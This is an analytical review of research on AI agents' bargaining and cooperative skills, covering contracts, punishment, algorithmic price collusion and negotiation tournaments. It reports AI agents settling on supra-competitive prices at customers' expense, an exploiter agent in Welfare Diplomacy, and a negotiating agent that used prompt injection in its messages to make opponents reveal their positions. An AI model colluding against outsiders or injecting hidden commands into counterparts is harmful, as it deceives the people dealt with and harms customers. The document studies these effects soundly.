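The Prisoner's Dilemma from *CoopEval* shows how much punishment is enough to deter defection. Suppose that after each round the players have an 80 per cent chance of playing another, as in the experiments on repeated play. A player that defects against a cooperator gains 1 immediately by getting 3 instead of 2. If the other player responds by defecting for a while, the first player gets 1 less in each round of mutual defection played than it would from mutual cooperation. The expected loss from one round of punishment is 0.8, which is too little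 to deter defection. The expected loss from two rounds is 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, which is enough.

Defecting forever would also deter defection, with an expected loss of 4. But if the original defection was an accident, each player loses 4 rather than 1.44. Hammond and colleagues similarly consider vengefulness a cruder way to sustain cooperation than carefully calibrated punishment.

Calibration does not help much if the agents disagree about what counts as defection. In one game that Stastny and colleagues designed, two players collect coins. Collecting certain coins together gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more, so a more equal arrangement lets the other player sometimes take coins alone. Some agents punished moves that served an impartial standard of fairness, treating them as defection. This caused conflict between two agents that were both trying to cooperate.

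Stastny and colleagues also built an agent that, before punishing its counterpart, checked whether the counterpart was following a different standard of fairness. If so, the agent could switch standards. In a simpler game, pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only if they had no acceptable standard in common. But an agent that accepts two standards will follow whichever one a stubborn counterpart insists on. The skill therefore reduces losses from conflict but also gives leverage to a counterpart that lacks it.

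### Mechanisms that need both sides' consent

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that multilateral commitments favour cooperation. One reason is that an agent free to refuse a contract will sign only if it expects to do at least as well as it would without one. Unilateral commitments can also be less effective. Tewolde and colleagues report a result by Jackson and Wilkie that players cannot achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma through payments that each commits to unilaterally. Some later work therefore requires the players to accept a contract before it takes effect.

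*CoopEval* compares several mechanisms for supporting cooperation among six language models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Payoffs are scaled so that 0 corresponds to everyone defecting and 1 to everyone cooperating. The average payoff was 0.07 with no mechanism, 0.59 when the same models played each other repeatedly, and 0.70 when they could use a mediator, a third party that follows publicly known rules to act for any model that delegates to it. The average was highest, at 0.80, with contracts, under which models pay each other for particular actions. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

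Reputation did much worse. The average was 0.32 when agents changed partners each round and saw their new partner's recent record. It was 0.23 when they also saw the records of that partner's past partners, so the extra information did not help. In theory, reputation should favour cooperation somewhat. Hammond and colleagues note that an agent could build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses from doing so and escape punishment.

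Contracts benefited some models more than others. A version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash without step-by-step reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under universal cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, though with wide uncertainty, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Being good at using contracts apparently included being able to gain from other models' willingness to sign them.

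A small game from *CoopEval* shows why requiring consent to a contract still leaves much room for leverage. Player 1 can either get 1 and leave player 2 with nothing, or get nothing and let player 2 get 10. Without a contract, player 1 takes the 1. If player 2 can commit to paying player 1 to choose the other option, any payment between 1 and 10 leaves both better off. The contract creates 9 units of extra value, but the consent requirement doesn't determine how the players split it.

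The form of the contract can also affect the division. On some boards in the game that Wyse and colleagues used, the red player could reach the goal alone but the blue player needed help. On these boards, one type of contract, which automatically paid for agreed squares, raised the blue player's average score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the red player's. In about half the cases, the two agents agreed to pay for equal numbers of squares.

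Another type of contract transferred points when a player reached the goal. On 39 per cent of the unequal boards, only one player received any points under these contracts. When the red player used take-it-or-leave-it tactics, it received an average of 7.4 points more than it gave. The agents seem to have found it easier to use a strong position when bargaining over a single number than when they had to work out which squares were valuable.

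A signed contract does not always reduce failure. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with automatic payments for squares, and 46 per cent with contracts in ordinary language. Agents usually agreed to pay for too few squares with both automatic payments and ordinary-language contracts, but with the latter they made fewer of the additional trades they needed. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so these results don't show how much a skilled agent could extract from a weaker one.

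What consent guarantees also depends on what happens if a party refuses. A ransomware victim who agrees to pay is better off for it, but only because the attacker has already locked the files. If someone sabotages a party's alternative to a deal, that party may willingly sign a contract it would have rejected before. Consent also protects only those who understand the terms and take part in the talks. In the grocery experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, some buyers agreed to pay more than the product was worth to them.

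Joint mechanisms are therefore easier to classify than individual skills, at least with respect to harm. If neither party can worsen the other's alternative beforehand, and both understand what they are signing, neither should expect to lose by it. Joint mechanisms are no easier to classify with respect to leverage unless they also fix how the parties divide the gains or, like an SPI, keep the parties' demands unchanged. Dafoe and colleagues were probably right to prefer multilateral commitments, but making a commitment multilateral is not enough by itself.

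### The skills side by side

The table gives the usual effect of each skill when one party has it, and a case in which the verdict changes.

| Skill | Chance of breakdown | Loss from breakdown | Division of gains | What changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding better deals | Little change | Rises, since a deal is worth more | Often even | The finder proposes only deals that give it the whole gain |
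| Modelling the other side | Falls | Unchanged | Favours the owner | Talks would have succeeded anyway, so only the price changes |
| Verified disclosure | Falls | Unchanged | Favours the side with the stronger position | Only one side discloses |
| Cheap talk | Falls if interests overlap | Unchanged | Can favour the speaker | One lie when the stakes are high |
| Deception | Often rises | Unchanged | Favours the deceiver | A target's bluff defeats a threat |
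| Unilateral unconditional commitment | Rises if both sides commit | Can rise | Favours whoever commits first | A firm commits to a standard that everyone wants to share |
| Unilateral conditional commitment | Falls in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Can rise | Depends on the terms | The condition supports a threat or a ransom |
| Punishment | Falls | Rises | Favours whoever defines defection | The parties disagree about what is fair |
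| Contracts that need consent | Usually falls | Unchanged | Open within the range both accept | One party has already damaged the other's alternative |

Few of these skills can be judged beneficial or harmful by name alone. The form of a skill matters, since adding a condition to a commitment can turn mutual defection into cooperation. It also matters who uses the skill, because bluffing convincingly can help a target defeat extortion or help a seller cheat an honest buyer. In the bicycle market, a $30 difference in what some buyers would pay determined whether insight into their limits saved sales that would otherwise have failed or only raised prices. "Commitment" is therefore too broad a category to promote or avoid as a whole. It is easier to judge a narrower skill, such as the ability to sign enforceable contracts in a market where either side can refuse and neither can sabotage the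 other's alternatives.

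## Effects on outsiders and the case for broad cooperative competence

Even a contract that both parties understand and sign freely can harm people who had no part in it. Whether a capability is beneficial depends on whose gains and losses count. Dafoe and colleagues treat harm to outsiders as a danger of cooperative skill itself, separate from the risk that the skill will be used to coerce. But they suspect that the benefits usually outweigh the harm if enough agents have the skill. If they are right, spreading cooperative skills widely matters more than sorting them into better and worse ones.

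### Exclusion and collusion

Exclusion is cooperation within a group that harms people outside it. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of criminals who use cryptocurrencies and reputation systems to deal with one another on the dark web. Another is rent seeking, in which people work together to transfer value from the rest of society to themselves instead of producing more. Greater unity within a country can also endanger its rivals.

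Collusion is cooperation that defeats useful competition. Competition can reward effort, reveal private information and direct resources to where they are worth most. When students share answers in an exam, the exam no longer reveals what each of them knows. Price-fixing is both collusion and exclusion, because it ends a useful rivalry at the customers' expense. The two factories that agreed to dump their waste in the river excluded the fishery, but they did not collude in this sense, because their agreement did not defeat any useful competition.

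AI agents can learn from one another to exclude outsiders. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two arbitrarily named groups and had them share out points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points between itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other. The group names alone produced a gap of only about 2 points between the shares given to the two other agents. On 11 of 15 OpenAI models, memory of the earlier rounds widened the gap by about 3.5 to 8 points, and agents also favoured strangers with the same group name.

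Chen also gave agents invented histories. Favouritism almost disappeared when the groups had treated each other equally in the history, and it reversed when the agent's own group had favoured the other side. The agents seem to have followed the norm they observed. Picking up local norms is a useful cooperative skill, but here it produced either fairness or exclusion, depending on the history. Some newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points almost evenly after real play, though Astra responded strongly to an invented history of polarised groups.

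### Two sellers and their customers

Algorithmic pricing, the use of software to set prices, shows how a skill can look beneficial between two agents and still do harm overall. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a simulated market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In its simplest version, if the firms charge *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, firm 1 sells

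*q*<sub>1</sub> = 100*e*<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> / (*e*<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> + *e*<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)</sup> + 1)

units per period. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. In this type of model, the customers' total gain, after paying for what they buy, is 25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator. The table compares the competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own price, with the price a single owner of both firms would choose.

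| | Price | Each firm's profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| Monopoly price | 1.92 | 33.7 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

For the firms, competition is a conflict in the broad sense, since both would be better off at the higher price. A skill that lets them settle on that price raises their combined profit by 22.9 per period. They share the gain equally, so neither gains leverage over the other. But customers lose 38.8. Of that, 22.9 goes to the firms, and the remaining 15.9 is a loss in total welfare, because sales fall from 94 units to 73 and the buyers who drop out would have paid more than the product cost to make.

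A firm that cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92 earns about 41, a gain of about 7 for that period. If its rival responds with one period of competitive pricing, the firm then loses about 11. The threat of punishment can therefore keep the price up, provided the firm cares enough about the next period. Punishment makes the arrangement less likely to break down, but the firms' customers would be better off if it did.

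### How AI agents set prices

Fish and colleagues ran this market with GPT-4 agents, telling them to maximise long-run profit but not suggesting collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices, which quickly settled above the competitive level. Agents whose instructions stressed profit earned close to the monopoly profit. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. To test whether concern about price wars affected pricing, the researchers replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent then set substantially higher prices. They also found prices above the competitive level with the newer GPT-5.2.

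But high prices alone do not show that agents have a harmful cooperative skill. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied simulated markets while they were running, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared how its rival behaved in the copy and in the original. Of nine models instructed but not trained by Tran and Yu, only one punished the cut. Others reached high prices by following rules that did not depend on the market. One small model, Qwen3-0.6B, initially charged far more than the monopoly price and earned less than it would have under competition.

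Tran and Yu then trained copies of this small model against different opponents. Copies trained against an opponent that matched their last price learned to keep prices high but not to punish. Some copies trained against an opponent that undercut them learned to match its cuts. Both kinds could earn the same profits when each played against itself, but only the second kind could enforce the high price, and it did so in just four of nine training runs.

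*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them. That is right about consumers, but the process still matters when deciding which capabilities to hold back. If prices are high because an agent misreads the market, making it more competent might lower them.

Keppo and colleagues found evidence that some conditions that help agents cooperate also support high prices. In their experiments with DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, two agents with long time horizons raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The increase was 10 per cent when one agent cared only about the present, and 7 per cent when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. Patience and transparency help two parties keep an agreement, which harms customers if the agreement is to keep prices high.

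How firms use a model also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high when competing against copies of themselves. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents instead saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from. This suggests that firms or regulators could protect customers without removing the underlying skill.

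Agents may also fail to keep a bargain that would hurt outsiders. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Andon Labs test in which three recent models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. If the models had been better able to make binding promises, the sellers would have benefited and their customers would presumably have paid more.

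Courts have begun to consider similar arrangements between real businesses. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a lawsuit by guests of Atlantic City casino hotels. The guests allege that the hotels gave private data on prices and occupancy to a shared program, Rainmaker, and followed its recommended prices about 90% of the time. In July 2026, a US appeals court ruled that their claims were plausible. It drew on a comparison with a person who collects every competitor's confidential pricing strategy and tells each what to charge. If the law forbids a person to do this, it may also forbid using an algorithm to do it.

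If the allegations are true, Rainmaker did much the same job as the mediators that helped language models cooperate in *CoopEval*, except that the hotels' guests had no say in the arrangement. The US Department of Justice has pursued a related case against RealPage, which supplies pricing software to landlords. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a department official urged companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. The advice concerns the flow of information between competitors and leaves each firm free to use capable software.

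### The alternative to choosing between skills

Dafoe and colleagues propose, as a baseline, the *Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial*, which states that large, widely distributed increases in cooperative competence tend to improve welfare overall. They give three reasons. Cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, and larger cooperative groups have historically been more successful than smaller, parasitic ones.

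The hypothesis that broad progress in cooperative skills is good on balance allows for some harmful uses, so the pricing example doesn't refute it. If the hypothesis is true, it weakens the case for advancing only selected skills, because holding back a useful skill that someone might misuse could do more harm than good.

### Direct gains and harm to outsiders

Successful cooperation, by definition, benefits the cooperating parties. Dafoe and colleagues call this benefit a first-order effect and harm to outsiders a second-order effect. They find it plausible that the benefit will often outweigh the harm when many agents become better at cooperating, though this depends on the social context and the kind of skill.

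The term "first-order" does not specify size. In the pricing example, the customers lose 38.8 and the firms gain 22.9. But if a general skill leads to many agreements, each worth 22.9 to its parties, and outsiders lose 38.8 from only some of them, total welfare still rises as long as fewer than 59 per cent are harmful (22.9 / 38.8 = 0.59). Most everyday agreements probably harm nobody, which favours the hypothesis. The threshold is much lower for severe harms. If outsiders lose ten times what the parties gain from a harmful agreement, one harmful agreement in ten is enough to cancel the gains.

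The possible benefits of cooperation also differ between settings. In the pricing example, competition already achieves nearly everything that cooperation could. If the firms and all their customers agreed on what was best for the whole group, the firms would sell at cost and the group would share the gains through separate payments. Their total gain would be 117.6, only 1.5 more than under competition. Cooperation between the firms alone would reduce it by 15.9. A country trying to prevent a war or a pandemic has much more to gain from better cooperation.

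Broad competence can help outsiders if it allows them to join the bargain. Suppose the fishery gets an agent of its own. It could pay the factories $150,000 to treat the waste, which would cost them $100,000 and spare the fishery its $200,000 loss. All three would be better off than with dumping. Counting the legal fees the factories avoid, the three would also be $40,000 better off in total than before the factories learned to settle.

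The fishery, however, is $150,000 worse off than before. It has to pay for clean water that it used to get free, unless the law gives it a right to that water. Access to a skilled agent therefore makes the outcome efficient without making it fair to the fishery. Some outsiders cannot bargain at all, including people who have not been born yet. Others have been too numerous to organise in practice, but AI might change that. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents could make coordination easier, and could also negotiate for consumers, compare prices and flag deceptive offers.

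### Coercive gains that cancel out

Dafoe and colleagues compare parties who all get better at coercion to two chess players who train equally hard. Both players improve, but neither becomes much more likely to win. Cooperative skills, by contrast, add up or even reinforce each other, so each party has reason to help others become better cooperators. If research cannot advance one kind of skill without the other, the coercive gains might largely cancel out while the cooperative gains remain.

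As Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison works best for coercion that only transfers wealth between parties. Even then, both sides may devote substantial resources to methods that leave the division unchanged. Destructive power is more troublesome because, in the bargaining model, the two sides' power can offset each other in the division of gains and still make a failure to agree worse for everyone.

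Dafoe and colleagues answer that destructive capabilities often cancel out through deterrence. They argue that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction because leaders who have them have become much less aggressive towards one another. In the model, expected loss falls only if deterrence reduces *q*, the chance of failure, by a larger factor than the weapons increase *L*, the loss from failure. If the weapons make war a hundred times as destructive, war must become more than a hundred times as rare.

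The nuclear record is too short to show this. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and no nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year throughout, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been 0.99<sup>77</sup>, or about 46 per cent. A far lower risk would also fit the record, so it can't be used to distinguish a very safe arrangement from a fairly dangerous one. There is also a selection effect, because a large enough nuclear war might leave nobody to assess whether deterrence works.

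### Unequal access

Chess training cancels out only if both players train. Sharp and colleagues describe three ways access to AI agents can be unequal: some people may have no usable agent, a worse one, or fewer of them. An agent's quality includes more than its intelligence. A fast agent with access to private databases may have an advantage over an equally intelligent one without them, and an aggressive disposition can help in a negotiation.

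Having more agents can give a party leverage even if every agent is equally skilled. Suppose each of the bicycle seller's agents finds a rival offer, equally likely to be anywhere between $100 and $160. One offer averages $130, and the best of five averages $150. If the buyer would pay up to $160, the average price under Nash's solution rises from $145 with one agent to $155 with five. A buyer with as many agents could look for cheaper bicycles, but a buyer with one agent would pay more.

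The effect on a whole population depends on how many agents have a skill. Suppose a fraction *f* of agents can destroy their counterpart's alternative, and agents meet at random. With the payoffs from the earlier model, agents with the skill expect 0.5 − 0.125*f*, and those without it expect 0.425 − 0.125*f*. Both payoffs fall as the skill spreads, and the gap between them stays at 0.075. Agents with the skill do better than if nobody had it only while fewer than 60 per cent of agents have it, so they have a reason to keep it scarce.

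If the skill is instead finding a better alternative for oneself, agents with it expect 0.55 − 0.075*f*, and those without it expect 0.425 − 0.075*f*. The average rises steadily, from 0.425 when nobody has the skill to 0.475 when everyone does, but the last agents without it expect only about 0.35. Everyone therefore benefits only if access is broad, and the skill could take a long time to become widespread.

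*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that less capable agents predictably lose in negotiations with stronger ones. It discusses two proposed remedies: basic agents for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials might work between two individuals selling second-hand goods, but a tenant often can't avoid dealing with a large landlord. A good basic agent seems more useful to the tenant, unless the landlord's agent is so much better that it wins anyway. The paper leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than existing kinds, since agents could help people against the online platforms that now have great power over them.

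Inequality between agents does not reliably protect outsiders either. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, prices still rose 21 per cent above the competitive level. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that groups of different models were not always less prone to collude than groups of the same model.

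### The success of larger groups

The historical argument begins with biology, where simple cells gave rise to complex cells, then to multicellular organisms, colonies and human societies. In human history, tribes gave way to cities, territorial states and eventually a global economy. Dafoe and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that better cooperation favours larger, more inclusive and broadly beneficial groups.

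These examples may suffer from survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a process only by the cases that lasted. The record also includes large empires that collapsed and small communities that larger states conquered. Survival is also a poor measure of welfare. A state can outcompete its neighbours because it is good at raising armies, while its own people live badly and its neighbours live worse. In nature, parasites remain common despite the success of larger organisms.

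Dafoe and colleagues themselves say that competition between groups plausibly drove all these transitions. If so, greater cooperation within groups developed alongside rivalry between them, and the history that supports the hypothesis is also a history of exclusion. It gives some reason to expect larger groups, but much less reason to expect that people outside them will do well.

Enlarging a cooperating group can make things worse for those still outside it, even though fewer people are left outside and the harm to outsiders would disappear if everyone belonged. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, customers remained outside the group however many sellers joined. Three patient sellers raised prices 36 per cent above the competitive level, compared with 22 per cent for two. Five sellers raised them only 3 per cent because they failed to sustain the arrangement.

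### What remains of the hypothesis

Broad cooperative competence is probably beneficial where most agreements create value, the people affected can take part or have legal protection, and access is fairly equal. Many ordinary dealings come close to meeting these conditions. The case for broad competence is much less convincing where agents can do great damage or where competition already serves the public well.

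People could also become the outsiders. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with what people want, would be much more dangerous if it were good at influencing others. It considers this a reason to be very cautious about advancing such capabilities before researchers can be confident of solving alignment. Giving many AI systems the same skills would not remove this danger if the systems cooperated against people.

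The hypothesis also describes what happens once progress is widespread, but developers have to choose what to build before then. In the meantime, it matters whether a skill helps both parties even if only one has it, as clearer communication can, or hurts those who don't yet have it, as the power to destroy their alternatives does.

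## Experiments that try to measure the two kinds of capability

Anyone who wants to advance one bargaining skill ahead of another first has to tell them apart in a working system. Prices, deal rates and game scores are easy to record, but an agent can improve most of them either by creating more value or by taking more from others. Since 2023, researchers have become better at separating these effects in ordinary haggling, but they have made much less progress with threats.

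### Welfare Diplomacy

In standard Diplomacy, seven players fight over cities and provinces called supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins, so even allies must eventually turn on one another. Mukobi and colleagues changed three rules. In their version, players score points each winter equal to the number of supply centres they control minus the number of military units they keep. The game ends after a fixed number of years. Nobody wins, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. A country with six centres and two armies earns four points that year. It would earn six without the armies, but its neighbours might then invade.

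The experiments used language models from 2023, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. To measure joint welfare, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of one model play all seven countries and took the seventh root of the product of the countries' yearly scores, which is called their Nash welfare. The result is zero if any country scores nothing, even if the other six average five points a year. GPT-4 did best, and both it and Claude 2.0 beat players that moved at random, but many of the other models did not.

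The second measure, exploitability, was the amount a player could gain by abandoning peaceful play. The exploiter began by behaving like the GPT-4 agent. Once the other countries had largely disarmed, or after three years, it switched to a strategy of conquest that another program had learned from the standard game. Near the end it disarmed again to collect points. A single exploiter profited at the others' expense, because the peaceful agents left themselves undefended and kept attributing good intentions to the country invading them. But when all seven countries played the exploiter's strategy, joint welfare was lower than among ordinary GPT-4 agents. Similarly, in the bargaining model, the power to destroy a counterpart's alternative helps a player who alone has it but hurts everyone when they all have it.

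Mukobi and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the ability to punish defectors. They may be right, but the games cannot show whether the models were unable or unwilling, and a model trained to be agreeable might not organise retaliation even if it could. They also found that GPT-4 agents took far more supply centres from one another under the standard rules than under the new rules. GPT-4 had the same skills in both games, so this difference shows that the new rules reward peaceful behaviour, but it is little evidence about skill. The samples were also small, with five games per condition and one game for each group of exploiters.

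The Cooperative AI Foundation has since funded a follow-up at New York University. The project tests whether agents in Welfare Diplomacy can form stable coalitions with unfamiliar partners and withstand exploitation.

### Inferring abilities from contest scores

Melting Pot is a collection of simple two-dimensional worlds in which AI agents meet others they did not train with. Twenty-three teams entered a contest based on it, and the organisers tested their agents in 51 new scenarios. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tried to work out which abilities explained the results.

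The organisers had labelled each scenario with the cooperative demands it made, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these demands. For each entry, they estimated its ability to meet each demand and a base rate of success when a demand is absent. An entry's expected score in a scenario is the product of seven numbers, one per demand, using its ability where the demand is present and the base rate where it is absent. Suppose an entry has a base rate of 0.95 and an ability of 0.6 at reciprocity. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, its expected score is 0.95<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.70. If the scenario demands only reciprocity, the score falls to 0.95<sup>6</sup> × 0.6, or about 0.44.

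The highest-scoring entries owed much of their success to high base rates, so they did especially well in scenarios that required no cooperation. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The winning team wrote rules by hand for each world. The contest was meant to reward cooperative skill, but it partly rewarded something else, and nobody could have seen this from the ranking.

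The method still does not separate beneficial skills from harmful ones. The scenarios that required teaching were the same ones that required sanctioning, so the estimates cannot distinguish an agent that is good at teaching from one that is good at punishing. The contest also scored only the average return of the agents under test, which an agent could raise by finding gains for everyone or by exploiting the others in the scenario.

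### Value created and value claimed

Negotiation researchers have long distinguished creating value, which enlarges the total, from claiming it, which enlarges one's own share. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) scored both in a tournament. They asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then had every agent negotiate with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. In one task, a buyer and a seller negotiated only the price of a chair. The other two tasks, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, covered several issues, so the agents could create value by trading concessions.

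Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often. In the tasks with several issues, they also created more value and earned more for themselves. Among completed deals, however, warm agents earned less than cold ones and did not create significantly more value, so their overall advantage came from reaching more deals. As a hypothetical example, suppose a failed negotiation earns nothing. An agent that closes 80 per cent of its negotiations at 45 points each then averages 36 points, while one that closes 60 per cent at 55 points averages 33, even though the second earns more per completed deal.

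Dominant instructions had nearly the opposite effect. Among completed deals, dominant agents earned more points but created less value with their counterparts. In the bargaining model's terms, warmth lowered the chance of failure and dominance added leverage. The evidence is correlational, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. It then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. Its counterparts' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4 per cent. The overall winner instead reasoned through both sides' priorities before each negotiation and kept opponents from extracting its own plans. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed.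 Careful preparation therefore seems to help an agent both create and claim value, though percentiles do not show which effect was larger in points.

All the agents in the tournament ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model even then, so the differences between them came from their instructions. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) varied the model instead. They ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. A buyer who knew whether demand was high or low bargained with a seller who did not. They had to agree on both a quantity and a payment, so they could reach a deal and still waste part of the possible gain by choosing the wrong quantity.

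More capable models created more value. The three companies' best models achieved 98.9 per cent of the largest possible joint gain, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest tier. The weakest tier also accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, which the best models never did. But two of the three models in the weakest tier, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for its lower average. Neither reasons step by step before answering. The third, Gemini-2.5-Flash, can reason this way, and it achieved 98.7 per cent. The ability to reason may therefore matter more here than general capability.

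Capability was a much poorer predictor of how the gain was split. When a model bargained against itself, the buyer received on average 40 per cent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. A difference in overall capability cannot explain an uneven split between two copies of the same model. The model must be better at one role or more inclined to concede in the other. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, created nearly as much value as its rivals but kept only 27 per cent of the gain when it sold to other companies' models.

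The agents' instructions about patience had the largest effect on the division, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment's design explained. This figure depends partly on the range of patience that Liang and Xu chose. At one extreme, they told an agent that a deal in the next round was worth only 40 per cent of the same deal now. With a narrower range, other causes would have accounted for more of the variation.

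Some agents also lose more deals than others when they press their advantage. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests models against a simulated counterpart that follows the same rules with each of them. GLM 5.1 scored 0.115 higher on surplus as a seller than as a buyer, but it reached agreement about 10 percentage points less often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.136 higher as a seller, and its agreement rate fell by only about 3 points. Measuring surplus alone would have made the two models look similar and missed the difference in failed deals.

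*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) found a similar risk in purpose-built statistical agents. These agents made aggressive proposals, which others often rejected, and gained more this way than people or language models did. People and language models had about the same total gains but used different strategies.

Shah and colleagues found in their house-sale experiment that models neglect the strength of their position, and that better models did not negotiate better. This need not conflict with Liang and Xu's result, because the house sale had a fixed gain of $10,000 to divide, so a better model could create value only by reaching a deal.

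### When one side has the stronger model

Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, which shows what happens when one side has a better negotiator than the other. The 52 per cent figure below is approximate because it is based on their report that swapping the two models' roles moves about 17 points of the gain.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Buyer's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
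| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | about 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |

When both agents start out weak, upgrading only the seller moves about 7 points from the buyer to the seller, and upgrading only the buyer moves about 10 points the other way. Upgrading both shifts the division by only 4 points. The two effects mostly cancel out, as Dafoe and colleagues predicted for skills that only move value between the parties.

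Anthropic compared a one-sided advantage with a shared one by running four copies of an office market, two with only Opus agents and two in which each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku. It also checked whether participants' instructions to their agents mattered. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher beforehand, and Anthropic found no significant effect after adjusting for this. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay significantly less. The choice of model mattered more than the instruction to be tough, which suggests that Opus got better prices through skill rather than toughness. But with only 69 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect like the one Vaccaro and colleagues found for dominance.

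Anthropic's figures cover prices and numbers of deals, but not how much each trade was worth to the two people. The nearest substitute is a survey in which participants ranked everything they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

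### Cooperation under changing rules

*CoopEval*, which compares contracts, mediators and other mechanisms, reports the average payoff for a group of models and for each model in it. The group average measures the joint gain, and the individual payoffs show how it was divided. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points and tested all possible pairings. Without a mechanism, every recent model defected almost all the time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions, except in a game with three players.

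One result suggests that the ability to design an agreement is separate from the ability to profit from it. Tewolde and colleagues had each model propose contracts and checked how often these would have made cooperation a rational choice. In a trust game, Claude Sonnet 4.5's contracts did so 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models. But other models collected much of the benefit, and Claude's average payoff with contracts across all four games was the second lowest of the six.

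Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which users gradually switch to models that earn more. With contracts, the average payoff rose from 0.80 to almost 1, the level of full cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash without step-by-step reasoning had earned 1.14 in the original mix of models, but it earned 1.00 in the final population because the partners it could take advantage of had mostly disappeared. Claude's payoff rose from 0.56 to 0.80.

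The experiments also included the stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to reach this outcome. They either did not identify the better strategy or did not expect their partners to follow it. Greed cannot explain these failures, because a player gains nothing by abandoning a partner who cooperates.

### Surrogate goals in language models

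A surrogate goal keeps leverage unchanged only if the agent takes harmless threats exactly as seriously as real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models can do this. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours, and in the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount.

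The team compared four methods. The first was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, which here meant training the model further on examples of the desired responses. The third split the task into three separate requests. The model first checked for a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The fourth was the same as the third, except that the team fine-tuned a model for the rewriting step.

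The team used versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from November 2023, and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024. All were more than two years old when the paper appeared in April 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

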